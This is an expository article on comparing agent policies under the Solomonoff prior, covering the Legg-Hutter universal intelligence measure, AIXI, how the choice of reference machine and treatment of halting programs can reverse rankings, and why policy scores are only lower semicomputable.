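# Comparing policies under the Solomonoff prior: why their scores cannot be computed and what approximations cost

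## Background: policies, the Solomonoff prior and the score of a policy

The Solomonoff prior assigns probabilities to everything a computer program can produce, giving short programs more weight than long ones. Ray Solomonoff developed it in the 1960s as a theory of prediction, but it can also be used to judge behaviour. The score of a policy, or rule for acting, is the sum of how well it does in every environment a program can describe, with simpler environments given more weight. No algorithm computes this score, so the question of which of two policies is better may have a definite answer that no procedure is sure to find.

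The subject belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, and to algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the programs that produce it.

### Agents and environments

An agent has two buttons, A and B. At each step it presses one of them, and its surroundings respond with a reward of 0 or 1. In general the response also contains an *observation*, such as a camera image or the position on a chessboard, but the two-button agent receives only rewards. The *history* is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far.

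A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. "Always press A" is a policy, and so is "press A first, then repeat the last button if it gave a reward and switch if it did not". A policy may also randomise by giving a probability for each action. An *environment*, written μ, is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward for every possible history, including the action just taken. "A always gives a reward and B never does" is an environment. These definitions don't depend on the agent's inner workings, and Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, mostly does not distinguish an agent from its policy.

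Environments can involve chance. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, "one" is right half the time, while "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess "one". If the coins might be biased, a policy that tracks the results and adjusts its guesses can do better than always guessing "one". The environment also sets the agent's goal by determining what earns a reward.

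Rewards arrive over time, so comparing policies requires a *utility function*, which assigns one number to each history. Another of Legg and Hutter's examples shows why the choice of function matters. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another spends 80 cycles exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent has 90 and the second has 36; after 1,000 they have 900 and 936. Which agent is better depends on how much the later rewards count. The usual method is *discounting*, which multiplies a reward by a factor below 1 for each step of delay. At a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten steps ahead counts for about 0.42, and the same reward a hundred steps ahead counts for just over 0.004.

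For the two-button agent, let the reward at step t have weight 2^(−t), so the first press counts for a half, the second for a quarter, and so on. These weights add up to 1, so the utility of any history lies between 0 and 1. The *value* of a policy in an environment, V(π, μ), is the policy's average utility there, taken over the chance events. Legg and Hutter leave out the discount and admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) restores the discount to make clear that the infinite sum converges.

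### From program length to a prior

The value defined so far is for a single environment. An agent that does not know which environment it faces needs a way to combine the values for different environments, and the Solomonoff prior weights them by program length.

A *universal Turing machine* is a computer that can run any program written for any other computer. We fix one such machine and call it the *reference machine*. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine output that object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Most strings of that length lack any regularity that would let a much shorter program print them. Changing the reference machine changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on the object.

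Now feed the reference machine random bits, one coin flip per bit, and let it treat them as a program. Any particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n). The Solomonoff prior of a string x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. In the notation of Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x,

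where |p| is the length of p. Strings with short programs receive most of the probability. This is a version of Occam's razor, the maxim that among explanations which fit the data one should prefer the simplest. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. Legg and Hutter point out that the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. The reason to expect 10 is that "add two each time" is a shorter description.

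In this form the prior covers only passive prediction, such as forecasting the movements of the planets, where the forecast does not affect what happens. An agent's actions do affect what it receives next, so in the interactive form the random program acts as the environment. It reads the agent's actions as it runs and prints observations and rewards in reply. Leike also gives an equivalent definition, which lists the environments and mixes them with fixed weights. The standard weight for an environment μ is 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit of description halves the weight.

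The list contains only environments that some program can describe. Legg and Hutter exclude the rest because some of them have no finite description, so nobody could run an agent in them on a computer. The environments cannot all have equal weight, because the list is infinite.

An environment's weight depends only on the length of its description, not on how hard the environment is. An environment whose observations need a long description gets a small weight, even if it is trivially easy because it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

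### The score of a policy

The score of a policy is its value in each environment, multiplied by that environment's weight and added up:

V(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

The score of a policy is its expected utility for someone who believes the Solomonoff prior. The prior's weights add up to at most 1, so the score cannot exceed 1. Leike observes that one computable environment always gives full reward and another never gives any, whatever the agent does. The first keeps every score above 0, and the second keeps every score below 1.

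For example, suppose that on some reference machine the program 0 describes the environment "A pays", the program 10 describes "B pays", and the program 110 describes "switching pays", in which a press earns 1 if it differs from the previous press and the first press earns nothing. These environments have weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. All other programs begin with 111, so the remaining environments have a total weight of at most 1/8. If we ignore those for now, the sum is one of the "weighted intelligence measures" of *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023), a family that allows any nonnegative weights and whose prototype is the weighting by 2^(−K(μ)).

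We can compare the two policies from earlier, "always A" and "stay or switch". The second begins with A, then presses the same button again if it gave a reward and switches if it did not.

| Environment | Weight | Value of "always A" | Value of "stay or switch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| B pays | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Switching pays | 1/8 | 0 | 1/3 |
| **Score** | | **1/2** | **2/3** |

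Where B is rewarded, "stay or switch" misses the reward on the first press, which is worth 1/2, and earns every reward after that. Where switching is rewarded, it presses A, B, B, A, A, B, B and so on, because it stays after each reward and staying is never rewarded. It earns a reward on every second press, for a total of 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. Its score is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/24 = 2/3.

"Stay or switch" scores 1/6 higher than "always A", and the omitted environments have a total weight of only 1/8. "Stay or switch" therefore also scores higher under this machine's full prior, however badly it does in those environments.

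### AIXI, and a grade for everything else

Some policy must have the highest score, and Marcus Hutter defined it in his work on universal artificial intelligence and named it AIXI. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) traces the idea to the late 1990s, when Hutter combined Solomonoff's theory of prediction with sequential decision theory, which covers choosing actions whose effects unfold over many steps. After each history, AIXI reweighs the environments by how well they predicted that history, considers every way the interaction could continue, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. If several actions tie, AIXI can take any of them, so strictly speaking it is a family of policies with the same maximal score.

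If the three toy environments are the only ones possible, the best policy is to press A first. If A pays, the environment must be "A pays", and the agent keeps pressing A forever. If A does not pay, the agent presses B, which pays in both remaining environments. On the third press, B pays if the environment is "B pays", and A pays if it is "switching pays". The agent presses B again because "B pays" has twice the weight. If that press does not pay, the environment must be "switching pays", and the agent alternates from then on. This policy earns as much as "stay or switch" in the first two environments and 3/8 in the third, where "stay or switch" earns 1/3. The best policy's score is 43/64, or about 0.672.

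So the ideal policy for the toy prior outscores "stay or switch" by 1/192, or about 0.005. The omitted environments have a total weight of up to 24 times this gap, so we can't tell which policy scores higher under the full prior without knowing what those environments contain.

AIXI defines perfect performance, but it is uncomputable, so nobody can build it. Any system that can be built falls short of it, and the natural question is by how much. Legg describes the step from the ideal agent to a measure as turning the problem around. If AIXI is the best possible agent, then the quantity it maximises can be used to grade any agent. Legg and Hutter presented a short version of this measure in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) and the full version a year later. They call it *universal intelligence* and write it Υ(π), but it is the same sum as V(π). *Measuring Intelligence through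 Games* (2011) presents the measure as the dual of AIXI. Hibbard notes that AIXI scores highest if it and the measure use the same reference machine.

People like this kind of score because it comes in degrees. The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, gives only a pass or a fail, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, argue that a continuous measure is more informative about incremental progress. A chess rating also comes in degrees, but it depends on which opponents a player has met. Once the prior and the utility function are fixed, Υ(π) depends only on the policy, so any two agents can be placed on the same scale. Whether to call the score "intelligence" is disputed, but under any name, a high score means that the policy does well in most simple environments.

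Legg and Hutter apply the scale to a series of agents. An agent that acts at random scores at or near the bottom. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low, since chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They rank a simple learner above both; it keeps a table of which action has led to reward after which observation. A version that remembers the last two steps scores higher, and one that also plans two steps ahead scores higher still.

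The order is plausible, but the arguments for it are informal. They are that the table-keeping learner beats the random agent in almost all environments and therefore has the higher score. The conclusion does not quite follow, because a few very simple environments can have most of the weight, and an agent that lost in those could win everywhere else and still have the lower score. Nobody seriously doubts the result for these two agents. But people want to compare more complex agents, and Legg and Hutter concede that it is usually difficult to establish which of those has more universal intelligence.

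Suppose someone has the full source code of two programs, each of which implements a policy. Once the reference machine and the utility function are fixed, each policy's score is a definite real number, whether or not anyone can calculate it. The problem is to determine which score is higher.

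## Choices that fix the score before any comparison

A policy has a definite score only after someone chooses a reference machine, a utility function and a way of handling programs that stop responding. Each of these choices can reverse a ranking, so two people who choose differently can rank the same two policies differently without either making a mistake.

### The reference machine

Suppose one universal machine can run another's programs when a 10-bit translator is placed in front of them. Moving from the second machine to the first then lengthens an environment's description by at most 10 bits, so its weight falls by at most a factor of 2^10, or 1024. Specialists in algorithmic information theory usually treat such factors as harmless. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), they call the choice of machine largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every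 choice.

For prediction this is reasonable. Log loss, a standard measure of a predictor's error, is the sum of −log₂ of the probability the predictor assigned to each bit that occurred. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, shows that the log loss of a weighted mixture of predictors never exceeds that of any member by more than −log₂ w bits, where w is that member's weight. For two machines 10 bits apart, this comes to at most 10 bits in total, however long the sequence is, so the average difference per bit approaches zero as the sequence grows. The constant can still be large, and Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, notes that a sufficiently poor machine makes the error bound arbitrarily bad.

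A score counts rewards from the first press, and discounting gives the early presses most of the weight, so nothing averages out in this way. On the toy machine from the earlier example, "stay or switch" beat "always A" by 2/3 to 1/2. An additional environment could be "patience pays", in which the first press earns nothing and every later press earns 1, provided the agent has never pressed B. "Always A" has a value of 1/2 there, but "stay or switch" earns nothing, because it switches to B after the unrewarded first press. If the shortest program for "patience pays" has 11 bits, its weight is 1/2048 and it hardly affects either score.

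Suppose a second machine runs "patience pays" when given the program 0. When a program starts with 1, the machine runs the rest of it on the old machine, so the second machine is still universal. Every old program is now one bit longer, which halves the old weights, while the weight of "patience pays" rises from 1/2048 to 1/2, a factor of 1024. "Always A" now scores 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and "stay or switch" scores half of its old 2/3, which is 1/3. All the other environments together weigh at most 1/16, which is less than the gap of 1/6, so the ranking also reverses under the full prior.

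### Bad universal priors

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how far this kind of rigging can go. They start from a lemma that mixing a universal prior with any one environment that a program can describe gives another universal prior, even if the original prior keeps only a small share of the weight.

Their best-known construction is the *dogmatic prior*. For any computable policy, however bad, they define an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows that policy, and gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. The dogmatic prior gives this environment weight 1/2 and the ordinary prior weight ε/2, where ε is small. An agent that follows the policy can never learn which part of the mixture is true, because both parts predict the same things. If it deviates, only the ordinary part can still give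 reward, and that part has a share of ε/(1 + ε). So whenever the policy's expected future reward is more than ε, following it is optimal, and an AIXI built on this prior will do so.

Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and the chosen policy gets only every third bit right. The dogmatic AIXI follows that policy and averages 1/3, while an agent that flips a coin averages 1/2. AIXI avoids this if it cares only about the next reward, because later punishment then doesn't affect its choice. Otherwise, experience doesn't help, because AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes but may never learn about the ones it avoids. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites the dogmatic prior as a notable example of how a bad prior can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

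The choice of machine can drastically change a policy's score. Leike and Hutter prove that, when one machine defines the score, another can be chosen to define AIXI so that AIXI's score comes arbitrarily close to the lowest any policy can get. Changing the scoring machine while keeping AIXI fixed can have the same effect. The scoring machine can put all but a small fraction ε of the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and every other first action leads to reward 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most ε, and any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 1 − ε. Every computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores within ε of the maximum on some machine.

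If the agent's lifetime is finite, the reference machine can be chosen so that no policy ranks above another. For an agent with two buttons and a lifetime of m steps, one such machine has every program begin with m extra bits, one per step, that determine whether the buttons are swapped at that step. Averaged over all settings of those bits, the two buttons are equally good, so every policy gets the same score.

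Two policies could be compared without weights if one did at least as well as the other in every environment and better in some, because it would then rank higher on any machine. A policy that no other policy beats in this sense is *Pareto optimal*. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is. Their proof takes two policies and a history that both can reach, after which they act differently. Some simple environment replays that history, then gives reward 1 forever to an agent that acts like the first policy and 0 forever to one that acts like the second. Another environment does the opposite. Neither policy is therefore better everywhere, so their ranking depends on the weights. Together with the mixing lemma, this means that for any such pair one machine ranks the first policy higher and another machine ranks the second higher.

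### Natural machines, averages and prices

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural choices; the one that makes all policies tie, for example, has no program of m bits or fewer. But "natural" is hard to define. They report an attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined a random walk among universal machines in which the chance that one machine simulates another depends on the length of the translator. A stable distribution for this walk would determine how much weight each machine deserves, but none exists.

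Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that this just moves the choice to the standard machine. Judging by their figures, it also seems unlikely to exclude every dogmatic prior. With ε = 1/1000, the dogmatic machine can run the ordinary one using 10 extra bits. For the ordinary machine to run the dogmatic one, the number of extra bits is the length of a description of the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, plus a constant. For a policy as simple as "always A", that description could well be short.

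Averaging over all universal machines, which may seem fairer than picking one, still amounts to picking one. Young proves that a weighted average of their priors is itself the prior of a single universal machine, so the choice of weights determines the machine. The proof covers passive prediction, where the agent's actions play no part.

A more promising approach lets the machine vary, but subtracts the number of bits needed to describe the machine from the policy's score on it. One measure of how agent-like a policy is works this way. The penalty makes the dogmatic trick less effective for complicated policies, because a description of the dogmatic machine has to contain a description of the policy. For simple policies, a dogmatic machine can still have a short description, so the penalty is small.

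One can also accept that the scores depend on the choice of machine. Sterkenburg describes a widespread Bayesian view on which any prior expresses assumptions that nobody can ultimately justify, so no prior is fully universal. Someone who holds this view will regard "π₁ scores higher than π₂" as incomplete without a specified machine, just as "the train is moving" is incomplete without a frame of reference, but the claim is still true or false once the machine is specified.

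### Programs that stop

Some programs respond to the first few presses and then halt or compute forever without printing anything more. Legg and Hutter's original sum leaves these programs out. But no algorithm can tell in general which programs will keep responding, so later work usually includes all programs. The probabilities of the possible next observations and rewards can then add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the *missing probability*, also called semimeasure loss.

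Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a small example, the "perilous" environment. The agent chooses action 1 or action 2 at each step and receives a reward equal to the number it chose. Whenever it chooses 2, there is a chance of 1/2 that the environment stops before paying. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t), as for the two-button agent. (Rewards here go up to 2. Halving them would bring the scores back between 0 and 1 without changing the order.)

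Always playing 1 is safe and scores 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always playing 2 reaches the reward at step t with probability 2^(−t), so step t contributes 2 · 2^(−t) · 2^(−t) to the score. If stopping counts as zero reward from then on, the total is 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so always playing 1 is better.

The missing probability can also be renormalised away. The usual method, due to Solomonoff, divides the probability of each possible next response by the sum of all of them, so that they add up to 1 again:

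ν_norm(e | h) = ν(e | h) / Σ ν(e′ | h), summed over all possible next responses e′,

where h is the history, including the action just taken. In the perilous environment the only possible response to action 2 is a reward of 2, with probability 1/2. Dividing 1/2 by 1/2 gives 1. The environment now never stops, always playing 2 scores 2, and the ranking has reversed.

| Treatment of stopping | Always 1 | Always 2 |
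|---|---|---|
| Zero reward from then on | 1 | 2/3 |
| Worst case, if rewards can only be 1 or 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Renormalised | 1 | 2 |

The right treatment depends on what stopping means. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret it as the agent's death. They prove that every policy has the same value as it would if the environment moved, with the missing probability, into a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Death is therefore the worst outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. They also prove that an agent which knows its environment and receives only negative rewards will choose certain death whenever an action leads to it.

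With ordinary probabilities, subtracting a constant from every reward lowers all scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. In the perilous environment, however, subtracting 1 from every reward changes the ranking again. Action 1 now gives a reward of 0 and action 2 a reward of 1, so always playing 1 scores 0 and always playing 2 scores 1/3.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they propose a second interpretation, in which a program that stops has only run out of predictions, as a three-day weather forecast does after the third day. The missing probability then represents ignorance, and one should consider every way of filling it in. The *Choquet integral*, a kind of average for such incomplete probabilities, here gives a worst-case score, the lowest expected utility over all the ways of completing them.

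If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst that can follow a stop in the perilous environment is a reward of 1 at every remaining step. Those rewards add 2/3 to the 2/3 that "always 2" earned before stopping, so its score is 4/3 and playing 2 is better. If 0 is also a possible reward, the worst case is 0 at every remaining step, and the score is 2/3 again. So the death reading and the worst-case reading agree exactly when the lowest possible reward is 0.

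None of the treatments is clearly correct. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, but they also see no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability. Renormalising can also change what an agent learns. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies an agent that uses the Solomonoff prior to predict its own actions along with its observations. If an adversary picks the actions, this agent can fail to learn an environment that just repeats each action back to it. After renormalisation, it learns every deterministic computable environment that keeps responding.

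Martin and colleagues show that under the Solomonoff prior the estimated chance of stopping shrinks to zero along the path the agent actually takes, because an agent only observes histories in which it survived. This does not remove the problem, because the score counts from the first press, when the agent has not yet survived anything. Most of the literature treats stopping as zero reward. When rewards are nonnegative, this convention also lets a program approximate the score from below.

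### The utility function

Even among discounted sums of reward, the choice of discount can decide which policy ranks higher. Consider only the three environments of the toy prior, with their weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and two policies: "always A" and a variant of "stay or switch" that presses B first. If step t has weight 2^(−t), "always A" scores 1/2. The variant misses the first reward in the environment that rewards A, gets every reward in the one that rewards B, and earns 1/3 in the one that rewards switching. It therefore scores 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/24 = 13/24, slightly more than "always A". If each step instead has a quarter of the weight of the one before, the first press alone counts for 3/4. "Always A" still scores 1/2, but the variant drops to 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/40 = 2/5.

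A general utility function can depend on anything in the history, not just the sum of rewards. Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, for example, value surprise. With a general function, someone also has to decide the value of a history that breaks off, whereas the obvious value for a sum of rewards is the total collected so far.

A history is infinite, so no program can read all of it. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) therefore calls a utility function computable if two programs can bound it. Given any finite beginning of a history, one program prints a lower bound on the utility and the other prints an upper bound, and both bounds converge to the true utility as the beginning gets longer. Discounted reward with weights 2^(−t) meets this definition. After n presses, the remaining rewards can add at most 2^(−n), so ten presses fix the utility to within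 1/1024.

Every computable utility function is continuous, which means that histories with a long enough common beginning have nearly the same utility. Suppose the bounds come within 1/100 of each other after 40 steps of some history. The bounds depend only on those 40 steps, so they apply to every history that begins the same way, and the utilities of all these histories lie within 1/100 of one another. If there are only finitely many possible actions, observations and rewards, then for any given precision, the same number of steps is enough for every history.

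The definition excludes some goals that sound simple. Let the utility be 1 if the agent ever presses B and 0 otherwise. If the agent has pressed only A so far, both values are still possible, however many times it has pressed. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which a discontinuous utility leaves no best policy. The agent receives a single undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first takes action 1. It should take the action at some point, but waiting one more step is always better. Policies can still be ranked here (acting at step 100 beats acting at step 10), but none is best. For continuous utilities, Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists.

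Utility also has to be bounded. De Blanc proves that if a computable utility function has no upper and no lower limit, every policy's expected utility is undefined. The proof covers priors that give every computable environment a positive weight, under a mild condition on how small the weights can be. The weights shrink at a computable rate as descriptions get longer, but the largest number that a program of a given length can print grows faster than any computable function of that length, and some environments deliver that much utility. The sum therefore contains infinitely many terms of at least 1 and infinitely many of at most −1. A computable utility function can be unbounded only if there are infinitely many possible observations or rewards, because with finitely many, continuity guarantees a bound.

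If stopping counts as zero, two policies for the two-button agent that agree on the first ten presses can differ in score by at most 1/1024, whichever machine supplies the weights. The infinite length of histories therefore causes little difficulty in a comparison, much less than the infinite list of programs does.

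## What can be computed about one policy's score

Neither AIXI nor the intelligence measure based on it is computable, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls "the big crux". But a program can compute more about some uncomputable quantities than about others. We fix the reference machine, keep rewards between 0 and 1, and count stopping as zero reward from then on. A program can then approximate the score of any computable policy from below, as closely as we like, but it cannot determine how close it has come.

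### A lower bound that keeps rising

To score a policy, we have to run it in infinitely many environments, and some of their programs compute forever without responding. If we ran the programs one after another, the first of these would hold up all the rest. *Dovetailing* avoids this by running all programs in parallel and giving each a growing share of steps:

1. Start with a total of 0.
2. At stage n, run every program of up to n bits for n steps of computation. Whenever a program needs the agent's next action, run the policy on the history so far and pass the action on.
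3. When a program p prints its reward for press t, multiply the reward by the program's weight, 2^(−|p|), and by the discount, 2^(−t), and add the result to the total. Count each reward only once.
4. Go on to stage n + 1.

Environments that involve chance need no special treatment. They read their coin flips as additional program bits, so each sequence of flips counts as a separate, longer program.

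The toy machine has three programs, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Once each program has responded to two presses, the total for "stay or switch" is 3/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 = 15/32, or about 0.469. After ten presses it is about 0.666, just below the policy's score of 2/3 in these three environments.

The total never falls, because no reward is negative. It converges to the score, because the procedure eventually reaches every reward that any program prints. A quantity is *lower semicomputable* if a program can produce guesses that never fall and that converge to it. The prior probability M(x) of a string x is lower semicomputable for the same reason. Leike and Hutter describe a procedure that adds 2^(−|p|) to the guess whenever a program p has finished printing x.

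### Why no matching upper bound arrives

Suppose the dovetailing has run for a year. Programs with a total weight of 0.70 have responded to so many presses that their later rewards hardly matter, and the policy has earned 0.40 from them. The other programs, with a total weight of 0.30, have printed nothing. The policy's score is 0.40 if they never print anything and 0.70 if they all turn out to reward every press.

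Now a program of weight 0.05 starts to respond, and the policy has a value of 0.6 there. The lower bound rises by 0.03 and the upper bound falls by 0.02, so the score lies between 0.43 and 0.68. A silent program that halts also narrows the interval, because it can't give more reward. But programs that compute forever in silence never narrow it. If their total weight is 0.20, the interval always stays at least 0.20 wide, even though its lower end converges to the true score.

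We can recognise some of these programs, such as a two-line loop that contains no print command. Recognising all of them would require solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

No method can compute the score to any desired accuracy, because such a method would solve the halting problem. For any program q, there is an environment that runs q and, if q halts, gives reward 1 forever after. Let w be the weight of this environment's program. If we could compute the score to any accuracy, we could run the dovetailing until the lower bound was within w/2 of the score. If q had not halted by then, it never would, because halting would add w to the lower bound and push it above the score. This argument works for every computable policy and every reference machine. It also shows that no computable rule gives a sufficient number of stages for each desired accuracy.

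### The adversarial sequence

The prior itself is uncomputable, and a second argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, shows why no one can repair this without giving up some computable environments. Sterkenburg recounts that Putnam used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic. Putnam showed that two plausible demands on a prediction method conflict, namely that it eventually detect every computable pattern and that it be computable itself.

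Leike and Hutter apply the argument to the Solomonoff prior. Suppose M were computable. Then a program could also compute M(1 | x), the probability that 1 comes next after the string x, and could build a sequence z one bit at a time:

z_t = 0 if M(1 | z_1 … z_(t−1)) > 1/2, and z_t = 1 otherwise.

Suppose the Solomonoff prior M were computable. Then a program could use M to output, at each step, a bit whose probability given the previous bits is at most 1/2. The first t bits of its output would have a prior probability of at most 2^(−t). But if the program is 500 bits long, M gives every beginning of its output a probability of at least 2^(−500). These bounds contradict each other once the output reaches 501 bits, so M is not computable.

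*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) defines a real number as computable if a program can approximate it to within 1/k for every k. Such a program can't always tell whether a probability is above 1/2 or exactly 1/2, but the argument still holds. If the estimates are accurate to within 0.1, each chosen bit has a probability of at most 0.6, and 0.6^t falls below 2^(−500) at t = 679.

The same construction applies to any computable prior. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* states the general result that every computable probability measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence.

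AIXI is not computable on any reference machine, by an interactive version of the same argument. If a program could compute AIXI's policy, another program could use it to build an environment that gives reward 0 while the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 forever after the first different action. AIXI would never deviate in this environment, and it would learn to expect almost no reward. But the environment has some prior weight w, and its posterior weight never falls below w because it predicts everything correctly. Deviating is therefore always worth at least w. Once AIXI expects less than w from continuing, it must deviate, which is a contradiction.

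AIXI is not lower semicomputable either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that the prior therefore does not cover environments containing another AIXI agent. A policy's score therefore does not reflect how well the policy would do against AIXI.

For a related reason, the prior includes programs that stop responding. No algorithm can list exactly the programs that respond to every press. If one could, we could write a program that, at press n, looks up the nth program on the list and gives a different response. This program would always respond, so it should be on the list, yet it would differ from every program there. Sterkenburg presents Solomonoff's theory, which Leonid Levin made mathematically rigorous, as a way around this problem. If the list may contain programs that stop, there is no contradiction, because at its own place on the list the new program waits for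 its own response and never prints one. An algorithm can list all these programs and dovetail them, but the ones that stop leave some probability missing.

### Degrees of uncomputability

The *arithmetical hierarchy* ranks problems by how far they are from being computable. Only its lowest levels matter here.

The lowest level contains *decidable* questions, which a program always answers correctly in finite time, and the corresponding *computable* quantities (Δ₁). The next level contains *lower semicomputable* quantities (Σ₁). If the score is above 0.4, the dovetailing eventually shows this, but if it is not, we may wait forever. *Limit computable* quantities (Δ₂) are harder. A program's guesses converge to the right value, but they may rise and fall on the way, and the program doesn't indicate when they are close.

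One level higher (Δ₃), an ordinary program's guesses may not converge. They would converge if the program could consult a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program halts.

The levels correspond to the logical form of a question. "Does this program ever respond?" means "Is there a stage at which it responds?", while "Does this program respond to every press?" means "For every press, is there such a stage?" Each alternation between "there is" and "for every" can make a question harder, and the one alternation in the second question is already enough that converging guesses cannot settle it.

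Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal for a perfect agent must be limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary machine can approximate it and it is useless in practice. A limit computable ideal at least has an *anytime algorithm*, which we can stop at any moment to get a provisional answer. But *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* notes that such an algorithm need not get closer to the ideal at each step, which makes it harder to call its output a sensible approximation.

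### The score after a history

The score so far counts from before the first press. Once the agent has a history h, we may want the policy's expected utility from that point on, which is a quotient:

V(π | h) = (prior-weighted future reward on histories that begin with h) / (prior probability of h),

rescaled so that full reward from then on counts as 1. Dovetailing gives rising lower bounds for the numerator and the denominator. The quotient of two rising numbers can move either way.

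Suppose "stay or switch" has pressed A and received nothing. The dovetailing first finds "B pays", with weight 1/4, where the policy earns all the remaining reward, so the estimate is 1. It then finds "switching pays", with weight 1/8, where the policy earns 2/3 of the remaining reward, and the estimate falls to 8/9. If it next finds a program of weight 1/16 that rewards every press except the first, the estimate rises to 19/21, or about 0.905. Later programs can raise or lower the estimate again.

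The score after a history is therefore limit computable. So are the conditional probabilities that the prior gives to the next bit, but Leike and Hutter show, with a proof they credit to Sterkenburg, that these are not lower semicomputable. If a program could approximate them from below, it could search for a continuation of the current string after which 0 has a probability of more than 1/2, append that continuation, and then append a 1. The search always succeeds, because after enough zeros the prior gives another zero a high probability. Repeating this forever produces a computable sequence in which the correct next bit has a probability below 1/2 infinitely often. This contradicts Solomonoff's proof that the probability of the correct next bit converges to 1 on a computable sequence. The argument holds for every reference machine.

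Someone comparing complete policies can avoid the quotient by scoring them from before the first press. An agent partway through its life can also avoid it when choosing its next action. Wyeth and Hutter observe that maximising the numerator is enough, because the denominator is the same for every action.

### Optimal policies

An agent that knows the best achievable value after each history must still work out what to do. Leike and Hutter prove these upper limits on how hard a best policy is to compute. The last row uses an older definition of value.

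| Policy | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for a known computable environment that never stops | Limit computable (Δ₂) | Computable (Δ₁) |
| AIXI | One level above limit computable (Δ₃) | Limit computable (Δ₂) |
| AIXI with the older, "iterative" value | Two levels above limit computable (Δ₄) | One level above limit computable (Δ₃) |

A policy is within ε of optimal if, after every possible history, its expected future reward is less than ε below the maximum. In a known environment that never stops, a program can find such a policy by looking far enough ahead that later rewards add almost nothing to the total.

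Exact optimality is one level harder to compute because of ties. Suppose both buttons have a value of exactly 0.6. The estimates might be 0.598 for A and 0.601 for B at one stage and the other way round at the next, so a program that always names the action with the higher estimate may keep changing its answer forever. Either action would do, but the program can't confirm the tie at any finite stage. A program that accepts a small loss ε can keep its current answer until the other action looks better by a definite margin, so its answer eventually stops changing. Leike and Hutter add that ε may shrink over time at any computable rate without changing the level.

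AIXI's exact policy is uncomputable on every machine, as the hostile environment showed. Leike and Hutter prove that policies within some ε of optimal are uncomputable too, but only on a machine built for the purpose. Its prior gives weight 1/2 to a special environment and 1/8 to the ordinary prior. The special environment behaves like the ordinary prior until the observations spell out a number n. From then on, one action gives reward 1/2 forever. The other gives reward 1 forever if program number n halts, and otherwise the environment stops. The better action's value is always higher by at least 1/8, so any policy within 1/9 of optimal must choose correctly for every n. Such a policy would solve the halting problem, so it can't be computable.

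Still, Leike and Hutter prove in their work on bad universal priors that on any machine some computable policies score arbitrarily close to the maximum. A policy that acts optimally for the first ten presses can lose at most 1/1024 afterwards, and a finite table can contain all the actions it needs. The special machine is a problem only for a policy that must be nearly optimal after every history, including histories with tiny prior probabilities. The right table always exists, but the theorem gives no way to find it.

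### The older iterative value

Hutter's 2005 definition of AIXI treats stopping differently. It averages the total reward for the first m steps only over histories that last all m steps, then lets m grow without limit, so a reward counts only if the environment never stops. Leike and Hutter call this the *iterative* value.

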